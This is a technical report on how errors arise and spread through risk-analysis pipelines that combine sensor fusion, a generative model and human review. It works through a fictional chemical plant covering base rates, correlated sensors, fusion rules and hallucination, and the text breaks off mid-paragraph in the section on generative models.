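# Error propagation in risk-analysis pipelines that combine sensor fusion, generative models and human review

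## What these pipelines do and how their errors are counted

A risk-analysis pipeline reduces a large stream of observations to a small number of decisions about possible threats. The pipelines in this report have three stages, each working on the output of the one before. The first stage, sensor fusion, combines data from several sensors, databases or reports into one estimate or alert. The second uses a generative model (a model that produces text, images or data) to interpret, summarise or filter the fused evidence. In the third, a human reviewer decides what to do. Organisations use some or all of these stages in security operations centres (the teams that watch computer networks for intrusions), weapons detection, military targeting and medical screening.

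### Three stages at one industrial site

A fictional chemical plant has cameras along its fence, vibration sensors on the fence, badge readers at the gates and a database of work permits. Anything the equipment registers counts as an event, such as a gate opening, a lorry stopping or movement in front of a camera. The plant has 10,000 events a day, nearly all of them harmless.

At 02:14 a vibration sensor on the north fence detects movement, and the nearest camera classifies a shape as a person. The fusion stage receives both readings, checks the database for a permit covering that stretch of fence at that hour, finds none and issues an alert. The alert contains only a place, a time, a score between 0 and 1, and the names of the contributing sources. The video and the raw vibration trace stay on a server.

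The generative model receives the alert and any records its designers allow it to retrieve, such as shift rosters or last week's incidents at the same fence. It outputs a paragraph and a recommendation to escalate or close the case. In many designs it also performs triage, selecting which alerts a human reviewer will see and in what order. In the third stage, the reviewer receives the paragraph, the recommendation and perhaps a link to the video, then decides whether to send a guard to the north fence or close the case.

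Some information is lost at each hand-off, the point where one stage passes its output to the next. The reviewer may then read "no permit on record" with no way to tell whether the database returned an empty result, the query failed, or the model produced the phrase on its own. The remedy is to keep provenance, a record of which source a statement came from, when, and through which steps, so the reviewer can trace the phrase back to the query.

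### Counting the errors of a single detector

In the simplest case, each event is either a threat or harmless, and a single sensor either raises an alert or does not. An alert when no threat is present is a false alarm. A threat that a pipeline stage fails to flag, or dismisses, is a miss.

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate describe the detector itself. The hit rate is the share of real threats reaching a stage that the stage flags or passes on, so a stage with a hit rate of 0.90 misses one threat in ten. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that set off an alert. Engineers can measure both rates on test events they already know to be threats or harmless, and neither rate depends on how common threats are outside the test.

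The other two rates depend on the surroundings. The base rate is the share of all monitored events that are real threats. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are for real threats, and it is the figure that matters to the people who answer them.

People often confuse the false-alarm rate, which is the probability of an alarm given harmless activity, with the share of alerts that are false. Even *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), a standard treatment of the problem for computer networks, defines the term in the first sense but elsewhere uses a "false alarm rate" of 50 per cent to mean that half the alarms are false. A vendor who advertises a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent tells the buyer very little about how many alerts will be real.

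### The base-rate calculation

Suppose that 10 of the plant's 10,000 daily events are threats, a base rate of 0.1 per cent, and that one sensor has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. The plant and these numbers are fictional, and later calculations start from the same numbers.

The sensor flags 0.90 × 10 = 9 of the threats. It also flags 0.05 × 9,990 of the harmless events, which comes to about 500. The day therefore brings about 509 alerts, of which 9 are real, and the positive predictive value is 9 ÷ 509, or 1.8 per cent. In general, with hit rate H, false-alarm rate F and base rate b:

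positive predictive value = (H × b) ÷ (H × b + F × (1 − b))

The same probability can be calculated using likelihood ratios, which are convenient when there are several pieces of evidence. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is when a threat is present than when none is. For an alert from this sensor the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. Before the alert, the odds of a threat are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. Multiplying by 18 gives 18 to 999, or about 1 to 55, which is the same 1.8 per cent. The alert raises the odds of a threat eighteenfold, but the event is still almost certainly harmless.

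Most people greatly overestimate the chance that a positive result is correct when the condition being tested for is rare. Psychologists call this the base-rate fallacy, in which people give too little weight to how common an event is and focus on the specific evidence. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99 per cent of the sick and 99 per cent of the healthy, applied to a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), a paper on automated inspection of structures for damage, describes the fallacy as especially common when people evaluate machine-learning models or other detectors where the target is very rare.

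Even if the plant's sensor caught every threat, the positive predictive value would rise only from 1.8 to 2.0 per cent, because harmless events, which produce all the false alarms, far outnumber threats. For half the alerts to be real at the present hit rate, the sensor would have to produce no more than nine false alarms a day, which means cutting its false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.0009.

Axelsson reached the same conclusion for a small computer installation. He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records, which makes the base rate 2 in 100,000. With a perfect hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms would be real. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be. That rate is still fifty times lower than the plant sensor's, but the alerts are no more trustworthy because intrusions in his example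 are also fifty times rarer than threats at the plant. Two decades later Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, wrote that the field still lacked a clear understanding of what a low false-alarm rate entails.

These figures depend on the base rate of threats, which operators seldom know. Axelsson admitted that data on real intrusion attempts were hard to get, and his figure of two per day was an assumption. When threats are this rare, the positive predictive value is almost proportional to the base rate. If the plant faces one threat a day instead of ten, the sensor's drops from 1.8 to 0.18 per cent with no change in the equipment.

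By contrast, more than 99.98 per cent of the events that the sensor doesn't flag are harmless, because on an ordinary day it leaves about 9,490 harmless events and one threat unflagged. A reviewer who never looks at unflagged events will nearly always be right to skip one, even though the sensor misses a tenth of all threats.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the sensor's alarm threshold would reduce the 500 false alarms, but the sensor would also miss more real events. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed for decisions based on noisy evidence, describes this tradeoff.

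Most detectors produce a score rather than a yes or no. Threats tend to score higher than harmless events, but the two ranges overlap. For example, a fox can score high and a careful intruder low. The threshold is the score above which the system raises an alert, and the operator can set it anywhere. Sensitivity is how far apart the two sets of scores lie, and changing the threshold does not affect it. Because the scores overlap, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite.

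If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is d′ = z(H) − z(F). The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the plant's sensor, d′ is 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93. Moving only the threshold, with d′ held at that value, gives the following results.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Threats flagged (of 10) | False alarms per day | Positive predictive value |
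|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.98 | 9.8 | 1,998 | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.73 | 7.3 | 100 | 6.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.43 | 4.3 | 10 | 30% |

The last row appeals to the person answering the alerts, who gets only fourteen a day, nearly a third of them real, but at that setting the system misses more than half the threats. The best row depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Only a better sensor or more evidence improves both columns at once.

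The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates the same dilemma for American policy makers with a hypothetical workforce that is coincidentally the same size and mix as the plant's: 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. The committee assumed a polygraph more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. With a threshold low enough to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail the test. A strict threshold fails only 39 loyal employees but catches only 2 spies. Overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure when threats are rare, because the strict threshold classifies over 99.5 per cent of the workforce correctly, while passing everybody without a test would be correct for 99.9 per cent.

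### What is left for the later stages

The polygraph example also supports using more than one stage. The National Research Council observed that medicine uses imperfect tests for screening, but seldom for very rare conditions, and then only with a far more accurate test or a better follow-up test for those who screen positive. The polygraph had no such follow-up test, and its results could at most trigger a detailed investigation. The council warned that finding the few true threats in a large pool of positives would be slow and expensive. Its committee saw good theoretical reasons to test in series but found no serious investigations of this approach in security screening.

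At the plant, the generative model and the reviewer are the follow-up test. They start from a better position than the sensor did because threats make up 1.8 per cent of the alerts that reach them, compared with 0.1 per cent of the original events. The model is there to reduce the human workload. If a person spent three minutes on each of the 509 alerts, one day's alerts would take more than 25 hours.

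The later stages may recognise the sensor's false alarms, which reach the queue, but they cannot recover a threat the sensor missed unless the model or the reviewer also looks at events it did not flag. Without that extra check, recall, the share of all real threats that the whole pipeline finds, cannot exceed 0.90 in this example, however good the model and the reviewer are. Each later stage can lower recall further by dismissing an alert about a real threat, a mistake known as wrongful closure.

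The new stages introduce errors that do not fit neatly into the categories used for sensor errors. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a generative model that its input or the facts do not support. If the model writes that the figure at the fence was carrying bolt cutters, but no camera image or report shows any, that is a hallucination, whatever its cause and whether or not a threat is present.

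The characteristic human error is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system without enough independent checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) separates errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows the system's wrong directions. Its evidence comes from cars, aircraft and missile defence, so it concerns people working with automation in general. Axelsson and the National Research Council calculate the errors of a single detector or test. None of this work includes a generative model between the detector and the person.

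### What can happen to an error at a hand-off

Safety engineers have terms for tracing a fault from one component to the next. The Software Engineering Institute (2016), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes each component as a source of errors, a path that passes incoming errors on, or a sink where they end. Four outcomes are worth distinguishing in a pipeline that includes a language model.

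An error may pass through the pipeline unchanged. For example, the camera classifies a flapping tarpaulin as a person, the model writes "person" and the reviewer reads "person". Neither the model nor the reviewer has tested the claim, although it may look to the reviewer as if both had.

An error may also grow as it moves through the pipeline. Suppose the clock in one badge reader runs nine minutes slow. Every entry through that gate fails to match the camera footage, and the fusion stage issues a false alert for each of the two hundred employees on the morning shift. Amplification can also overstate confidence, as when a doubtful score of 0.55 reaches the reviewer as a flat statement that an intruder is present.

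The third possibility is that the error changes form, which is where a generative model makes the most difference. Suppose that, in the tarpaulin example, the permit database failed to respond at 02:14. The fusion stage has a false alarm and an empty field, and the model turns the two into a sentence saying that an unauthorised person is at the north fence. The missing reading has become a claim that somebody lacks permission to be there, and the false alarm is now a false written finding that can go into a case file and turn up months later as background to another alert. Much older software has produced the same effect with people doing the writing. Kahn and colleagues recount how bookkeeping errors in a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement.

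Finally, a stage may catch the error. Whether it can depends largely on the kind of error. The Software Engineering Institute distinguishes between value errors that a component can detect from the value alone and those it cannot recognise with the information available. A fence thermometer reading of 900 degrees is of the first kind, and a simple range check will discard it. The slow clock is of the second kind, because 08:51 is a valid time of day and only a comparison with something outside the badge reader exposes the error. The false finding about the tarpaulin is also of the second kind. The sentence is grammatical and plausible, and nothing in its wording reveals that the database never responded, so the reviewer has to open the video or the query log to catch the error.

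## How combining sensors removes, creates and hides errors

A second sensor can correct some of the first one's errors, provided the two don't fail for the same reasons. Suppose the plant adds a sensor with the same hit rate (0.90) and false-alarm rate (0.05) as the first, and both monitor all 10,000 daily events. The fusion stage must now combine two outputs into one, and the simplest rules are to alert when either sensor fires or only when both do.

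Assume for now that the sensors' errors are independent. For a harmless event, a false alarm from one sensor then doesn't change the chance of a false alarm from the other, and the same is true of misses for a threat. Under the either rule, a threat goes undetected only if both sensors miss it. This happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the hit rate rises to 0.99. The false-alarm rate nearly doubles, to 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, or about 974 false alarms a day. Requiring both sensors to fire gives a hit rate of 0.9² = 0.81 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05² = 0.0025, or about 25 false alarms a day.

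The plant could also have cut its false alarms by raising the threshold on one sensor, so the fair comparison is between the pair and a single sensor with the same number of false alarms. With the bell curves used earlier, a single sensor limited to 25 false alarms a day has a hit rate of about 0.55, against 0.81 for the pair. Adding a third sensor of the same quality and using a two-out-of-three vote would improve on the original sensor in both respects, with a hit rate of 0.97 and about 72 false alarms a day.

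### When the sensors fail together

Sensors on the same fence rarely make errors independently. A gust that rattles the fence can also lift a tarpaulin in front of the camera, and a deer can set off both the fence sensor and the camera. The gust and the deer are common causes, meaning single events or faults that make several components fail at once.

The correlation ρ between two sensors' false alarms measures how far they coincide, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. If each sensor has a false-alarm rate p, the covariance of their alarms is the probability that both fire minus p², and the variance of each is p(1 − p). Correlation is the first divided by the second, so

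probability that both fire = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.3, the probability that both sensors raise a false alarm together is 0.0025 + 0.01425 = 0.01675. The two-sensor rule therefore produces about 167 false alarms a day instead of 25, although each sensor's own false-alarm rate is unchanged.

| Rule | Hit rate | False alarms per day | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.90 | 500 | 1.8% |
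| Either fires, independent errors | 0.99 | 974 | 1.0% |
| Both fire, independent errors | 0.81 | 25 | 24.5% |
| Both fire, false alarms correlated at 0.3 | 0.81 | 167 | 4.6% |

A single sensor with its threshold raised until it gave 167 false alarms a day would have a hit rate of about 0.79. The pair's hit rate is 0.81, so a fairly modest correlation has removed nearly all the benefit of adding the second sensor.

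Misses can coincide too, since an intruder who moves slowly and keeps low is hard for both sensors to detect. If misses also have a correlation of 0.3, the share of threats that both sensors miss rises from 0.01 to 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.037, so the either rule's hit rate falls from 0.99 to 0.963. The plant can estimate the correlation of false alarms from a few weeks of harmless events, but to estimate the correlation of misses it needs many real threats, or staged ones that resemble them.

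### Weighting the sensors' answers

Counting votes treats a good sensor and a poor one alike. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best way to combine yes-or-no decisions from detectors whose settings are fixed. Their rule starts with the log of the prior odds, which depends on the base rate, and adds a term for each sensor:

log odds of a threat = log prior odds + log(H ÷ F) for each sensor that fired + log((1 − H) ÷ (1 − F)) for each sensor that stayed silent

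For the plant, the prior odds of 1 to 999 have a natural logarithm of −6.91. Each alert adds log 18, or 2.89, so two alerts bring the total to −1.13, which is odds of 0.324 and a probability of about 24.5 per cent, as in the table. If one sensor fires and the other does not, the missing alert subtracts 2.25 and the probability is only about 0.19 per cent. A poor sensor, with a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, would add 0.69 when it fired, about a quarter of what a good one adds.

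The rule also determines whether the fusion stage should alert when either sensor does or only when both do. It should alert when the odds of a threat exceed the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a miss. When one of two identical sensors alerts and the other doesn't, the odds of a threat are about 1 to 527, so alerting on either sensor is right only if a miss is more than about 527 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is between about 3 and 527 times as harmful, the fusion stage should alert only when both sensors do.

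Engineers have applied the formula well outside radar and surveillance. For example, *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices* (2015) used it to decide whether a phone was still in its owner's hands, combining decisions based on writing style, app use, web browsing and location.

The inputs to the optimal fusion rule are harder to obtain than the formula itself. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) lists them as each sensor's error rates, the prior probabilities and the costs. The sensors' decisions must also be independent of one another, given whether a threat is present. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) adds that the rule is optimal only for the information contained in the sensors' yes-or-no decisions. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, camera scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes", and no later rule can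 distinguish them.

If the plant's false alarms have a correlation of 0.3 and the fusion stage assumes none, it will report a 24.5 per cent probability of a threat after two alerts, when the true probability is 4.6 per cent. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extended the fusion rule to dependent sensors by adding correlation coefficients "of all orders", meaning for every pair, every trio and so on. Ten sensors have 1,013 such combinations, each needing one coefficient for harmless events and another for threats, and the plant will not have the data to estimate them all.

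### One report counted three times

Correlation is worst when one record is a copy of another. Suppose the camera's alert at 02:14 goes into the alarm log. The shift-report system imports the log, and the regional incident database imports the shift report. The fusion stage queries all three, finds three records of a person at the north fence, and treats them as independent sources.

One alert multiplies the odds of a threat by 18. If that alert is copied and counted as three independent alerts, the odds are multiplied by 18 × 18 × 18 = 5,832, which turns prior odds of 1 to 999 into nearly 6 to 1. The computed probability is then about 85 per cent, when it should be about 2 per cent. If this happened to all 509 of one sensor's daily alerts, adding up the computed probabilities would give more than 430 real threats a day instead of the actual nine.

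People who design sensor networks call this data incest. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) describes it as double counting by participants who don't know the layout of the network that carried the information to them, and identifies overconfidence as the result. The plant's fusion stage doesn't know the layout either, because nothing in the three records shows that two of them came from the first. A summary written by a generative model can likewise be counted as a new source after someone files it.

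The exact way to avoid counting shared information twice is to subtract it before adding two sources together. According to *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019), this requires tracking the pedigree of every piece of information sent or received, which becomes cumbersome and takes a lot of computation when the network can have any shape.

A fusion stage cannot always subtract duplicated information exactly. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) describes a small network in which a first estimate feeds into several later ones, and a final participant combines the last two. If the final participant also receives the first estimate directly, it can subtract the extra copies exactly. Without that direct link, it cannot, because it has only mixtures that contain the first estimate. At the plant, a fusion stage would have this problem if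 it could read the shift report and the regional database but not the alarm log.

### Fusing estimates when the correlation is unknown

Sensors also produce estimates, such as an intruder's position, along with a variance that measures the estimate's uncertainty. Suppose two tracking programs each locate the intruder along the fence with a variance of 1 square metre. Averaging the two positions halves the variance to 0.5 if their errors are independent, but leaves it at 1 if both programs have the same error because a camera mount was badly surveyed. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the true variance of the average is (1 + ρ) ÷ 2.

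Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a method in 1997, covariance intersection, for cases where nobody knows ρ. It combines the two variances using a weight ω between 0 and 1:

1 ÷ P = ω ÷ P₁ + (1 − ω) ÷ P₂

With P₁ = P₂ = 1, the result is P = 1 whatever the weight. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses the same numbers and notes that the method rightly shows no gain in precision, since the inputs give no evidence of one. By contrast, a program that assumes independence and repeatedly fuses an estimate with copies of itself will report variances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on towards zero, even though there are no new observations.

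Covariance intersection is more useful when the estimates have different strengths. Suppose one camera locates the intruder with a variance of 1 along the fence and 9 across it, and a second camera has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions, so the total uncertainty is much lower than with either camera alone. Fusion that assumed independence would report 0.9 in both directions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes choosing the weight ω to minimize the total uncertainty, and notes that the result is consistent whatever the true correlation. Consistent means that the reported uncertainty is never smaller than the real uncertainty, as long as no input understates its own.

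The method achieves this safety by giving up precision. If the two cameras' errors were independent, the plant would report twice the necessary variance, as if it had discarded half its data. *State Estimation* (2026) calls the method pessimistic because it treats all inputs as totally correlated and so cannot use any independent information they contain.

Covariance intersection works on estimates with variances, so it does not apply directly to yes-or-no alerts. The plant could borrow the idea by weighting the logs of the likelihood ratios, with weights that add up to 1. Three copies of one alert would then count as a single alert, and the probability would stay at 1.8 per cent. But two independent alerts would also leave the probability at 1.8 per cent instead of raising it to 24.5 per cent.

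### Zadeh's objection to Dempster's rule

Some fusion systems use belief functions, also known as Dempster–Shafer theory, because a sensor often can't narrow an event down to one cause. The system can assign part of the belief, or mass, from a sensor to a set of possibilities. For a camera, it might assign 0.7 to "a person" and 0.3 to "a person or an animal", without dividing the 0.3 between the two.

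Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying each mass from one by each mass from the other. It assigns each product to the overlap between the sets those two masses belong to. If the sets don't overlap, the rule discards the product as conflict. Finally, it scales up the remaining products so that they add up to 1.

In a 1979 memo, the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh objected to that last step with an example in which two doctors examine a patient. In the R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a software package for belief functions, the first doctor puts 0.99 on meningitis and 0.01 on a brain tumour, and the second puts 0.99 on concussion and 0.01 on a brain tumour. The conflict between meningitis and concussion accounts for 0.9801 (0.99 × 0.99). Each doctor's main diagnosis also conflicts with the other's brain tumour, and these two conflicts account for 0.0099 each. The remaining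 0.0001 is all on the tumour. The rule scales this up to 1, which makes a brain tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

Defenders of the rule blame the inputs. The R Project guide cites a 2005 reply by R. Haenni, who attributed the result to the way Zadeh had modelled the situation. The first doctor gave concussion no mass at all, which under the rule means that concussion is impossible. Ordinary probability has the same weakness, because multiplying the two doctors' probabilities and rescaling them also makes the tumour certain. If each doctor had instead assigned 0.98 to their own main diagnosis, 0.01 to the other's and 0.01 to the tumour, the combined figure for the tumour would be about 0.5 per cent.

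The R Project guide reworks the example so that each doctor reasons only about the two diseases they considered, and the patient could have any disease that either doctor considers possible. The tumour's plausibility, or how far the evidence leaves it open, then falls to 0.02, while meningitis and concussion each keep 0.99. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original unsolved.

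Other researchers changed Dempster's rule. Philippe Smets proposed leaving out the rescaling and accepting that the true answer might not be on the list, as *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) recounts. The 0.9999 of conflict then stays visible in the output. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several alternatives on a milder version of the example, with masses of 0.9 and 0.1. Dempster's rule again makes the tumour certain, while the rule of Dubois and Prade gives it 0.01 and puts 0.81 on "meningitis or concussion", which is much closer to what the doctors meant.

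Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, tried to settle the matter with an electrical circuit. They represented each doctor's beliefs as currents through three lamps, joined the two circuits, and got shares of about 0.10 for the tumour and 0.45 for each of the other two diagnoses. They concluded that nature does not follow Dempster's rule. This is weak evidence, because currents from two branches add up, so the circuit will average its inputs whether or not averaging is the right way to combine opinions.

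Their other example is more worrying for a risk-analysis pipeline. In a version adapted to the plant, the camera assigns 0.7 to "a person" and 0.3 to "a person or an animal". The vibration sensor assigns 0.8 to "wind", 0.1 to "a person or an animal" and 0.1 to "anything". Dempster's rule returns the camera's original figures, 0.7 and 0.3, so the vibration sensor's strong evidence for wind has no effect. This happens because the camera's classifier has no category for wind and so gives it zero mass, which the rule treats as proof that the cause is not wind.

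### Wrong matches and old records

All these rules assume that the readings have been correctly matched to the same event. Suppose the permit database uses both "N2" and "North 2" for stretches of fence, and the fusion stage fails to connect the two names. An electrician with a valid permit then appears to have none. If 2,000 of the plant's daily events depend on a permit and the match fails for 2 per cent of them, this fault alone causes 40 false alarms a day, more than the plant's two independent sensors produce when both must fire. A wrong match can also cause a miss, for instance if the fusion stage attaches the electrician's permit to an intruder thirty metres away.

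The fusion stage may also split one object into two. The camera and the vibration sensor both detect the intruder, but their clocks or map positions differ slightly, so the fusion stage opens two cases with one sensor in each. If the plant requires detections from both sensors, neither case raises an alert. Under this rule, splitting one threat in ten lowers the hit rate from 0.81 to about 0.73, although both sensors detect threats as often as before. If either sensor is enough, the plant gets two alerts about one person, and a reader may well take them for two people.

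Matching data from different sensors is hard even when done carefully. *CATS-V2V* (2025), a driving dataset recorded from several vehicles, aligns camera images with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A spinning lidar scans different objects at different moments, so an image and a scan with nearly the same timestamp can still show the same car in two places. Pairing the data by timestamp recovered only 39 per cent of objects with at least 50 per cent overlap. Aligning each object separately raised this to 59 per cent.

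Old records cause a related error because fusion programs usually give more weight to the estimate with the smaller variance. Suppose a survey 100 days ago placed a storage tank at the zero mark with a variance of 1 square metre, and a camera now places it 20 metres away with a variance of 9. Weighting by precision gives the survey nine-tenths of the weight, so the fused position is only 2 metres from the old one, with a reported variance of 0.9. The survey's variance doesn't account for the tank having moved since. If the program added 1 square metre to that variance for each day since the survey, the fused position would be more than 18 metres from the old one. An outdated target record was also at issue in the strike at Minab, in Iran.

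In driving systems, sensor data can be too old after a tenth of a second. In *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on private data from vehicles run by Zoox, a self-driving company. The detector found 37.6 per cent of pedestrians when the lidar, radar and camera data were synchronised, but only 5.7 per cent when the camera images were 100 milliseconds late. With the camera switched off, it found 37.5 per cent, so late images reduced pedestrian detection far more than missing images did.

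The detector had received the time difference of every lidar and radar point as an input, but its training data had contained no late images and it could not use that information. After Fan and colleagues added artificially delayed data equal to 1.25 per cent of the original training set, the detector found 34.4 per cent of pedestrians when the camera images were late.

Late lidar data can do as much damage. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) found that delaying lidar data by a single frame cut car-detection accuracy by up to 88.5 per cent. With longer delays, the detector drew boxes closer to where the cars had been, even though the current camera image showed them elsewhere. The software that pairs the two streams compares only their timestamps, without checking whether the contents agree.

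### Learned fusion with a damaged sensor

The detectors in these timing tests merge camera and lidar data inside a neural network, where training rather than an explicit rule determines how much each sensor counts. Most published tests of such networks come from self-driving research, and they cover only the fusion stage, with no generative model or reviewer after it.

In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) retrained several established detectors under the same conditions on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, then removed or corrupted one sensor at a time. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections. The table shows their results for BEVFusion-MIT, a widely used design, and for two attempts to make it more robust.

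| Version of BEVFusion-MIT | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| Random removal of a sensor during training | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| Separate camera path, learned weighting and staged training | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |

The fused detector scored zero even though the cameras were still working. A camera-only detector scored 32.6 on the same recordings, so the fused detector was failing to use evidence that was enough for a simpler one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to over-reliance on lidar during training. Their design adds a camera path that they train first without lidar. It scores 32.8 when lidar is missing, about the same as the camera-only detector.

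Randomly removing sensors during training helps some designs more than others. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that a network trained this way kept 85.2 per cent of its full score without cameras and 67.3 per cent without lidar. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) found a trade-off across models between peak accuracy and robustness. Its own detector scored highest with both sensors working, at 67.4, but a rival, UniBEV, scored highest on cameras alone, at 35.

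A sensor that supplies bad data while staying connected, synchronised and calibrated is harder to notice than a missing one, because the data still arrive in the expected form and the network processes them as usual. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) studied such faults in *Repair Before You Fuse*. In their tests of a detector called Focals Conv-F, average precision for cars fell from 85.9 on clean data to 34.6 in simulated snow. The average over all 20 simulated faults was 73.7, which hides how badly snow affects the detector. A small repair module, trained while the rest of the detector stayed fixed, raised the snow score to 54.7, though each full set of results comes from a single training run.

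Fusing a bad sensor with a good one can be worse than using the good one alone. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) identifies this as a recurring failure in networks that label every part of a scene, where sensor failures and drifting calibration can lower quality by 5 to 16 points. A network that estimated each sensor's reliability lost 1.2 points when a sensor failed, while the comparison model lost about 5.

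Weather is harder to handle because it affects both sensors at once. In simulated snow at the fourth of five severity levels, Zhang and colleagues report scores of 7.0 for BEVFusion-MIT, the fused detector, and 11.9 for CenterPoint, which uses lidar alone. In the heaviest fog, the fused detector scores higher, at 50.0 against 34.7. A plant can't assume that the sensor combination that performs best on a clear day, or even in fog, will perform best in snow.

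### What the fused score leaves out

Suppose an alert reaches the generative model with a fused score of 0.85. That score could come from three independent sensors firing together or from one camera report copied into three databases. A guard should set out immediately in the first case, but in the second the alarm is false about 55 times out of 56.

A low score can be just as misleading. If the camera fires and a working vibration sensor does not, the probability of a threat is 0.19 per cent. If the vibration sensor has lost power, it provides no evidence either way, and the probability is 1.8 per cent. A fusion stage that stores both conditions as "no detection" will give both alerts the lower score. In a queue sorted by score, an alert for an intruder at the stretch of fence with the unpowered sensor then ends up near the bottom, where triage is most likely to close it.

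A learned system's internal weights are not a substitute for a measure of sensor reliability. Zhang and colleagues' network computes a coefficient that shifts it between lidar-guided and camera-only processing. When the lidar failed completely, the coefficient's average fell from 0.81 to only about 0.49. They warn that the coefficient is not a calibrated estimate of the lidar's reliability, so a reviewer who saw 0.49 might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the lidar was half working.

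To tell these cases apart, the next stage would need the separate readings behind the score, their provenance, the condition of every sensor that should have responded, and measures of how strongly the sources disagreed and how certain the match between them was. Without this information, the model has no basis for writing that "three sensors confirmed" an intruder, and the reviewer can't tell from the score whether they did.

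## How generative models add errors and change their form

After receiving a fused alert, the plant's generative model may have to describe what the sensors recorded, explain it, fill in missing data, rank the alert against others and decide whether to close it. Each task can introduce a different kind of error, and some of these errors hide the sensor fault that caused them.

### What can go wrong in each task

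A generative model can add things that were never there, even when its task is only to describe a recording. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a framework for studying AI hallucinations, reports that OpenAI's speech-to-text system, Whisper, fabricated misleading content in transcripts of medical conversations. A false line in a transcript has the same style as the true lines around it, so a reader has no reason to doubt it in particular.

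A description can also leave things out. Suppose the alert contains "person, 0.55, lens wet" and the model writes "Camera 4 detected a person at the north fence". The sentence contains no invented detail, but it drops the score and the warning about the lens. If the camera's scores are accurate, about 45 of every 100 sentences like this, written from alerts with a score of 0.55, will be wrong.

A generative model can add an error by linking unrelated facts in its explanation. For example, a vibration sensor might lose power on Tuesday and a camera might trigger an alert on Thursday. A model asked to explain both events may write that an intruder disabled the sensor before approaching the fence, which turns the power failure into evidence of a threat.

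Generative models can fill gaps in the data with plausible but invented details. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, Takano (2026) had a model rewrite CVs to suit job advertisements. The CVs deliberately contained no names, but in 6 of 60 outputs the model made up identity details for the candidate. Similarly, if the plant's camera lost three minutes of footage, a model might write that the figure stayed at the fence throughout.

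How the model ranks and closes alerts determines what the reviewer sees. An alert ranked too low may wait until the shift ends, and one closed wrongly never reaches the reviewer. Accuracy is a poor guide to this risk, as it is with the polygraph. A model that closed all 509 of the plant's daily alerts would be right 98.2 per cent of the time. A more careful model might close 400 alerts, including one about a threat. Although 99.75 per cent of its closures would be right, it would lower the pipeline's recall from 0.90 to 0.80.

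*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, distinguishes factuality, whether a model's claim is correct, from source faithfulness, whether the supplied evidence supports it. If the permit query failed but the person at the fence was an intruder, "no permit on record" happens to be true, though the model had no evidence for it. A plant that graded its model only by how cases turned out would count that sentence as a success. The survey also uses the label "unknown" for claims that the available evidence can't decide, such as whether a permit existed before somebody reruns the query.

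### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces guessing to both stages of a model's training. In the first, pretraining, developers fit the model to a huge body of text so that it learns which statements are likely.

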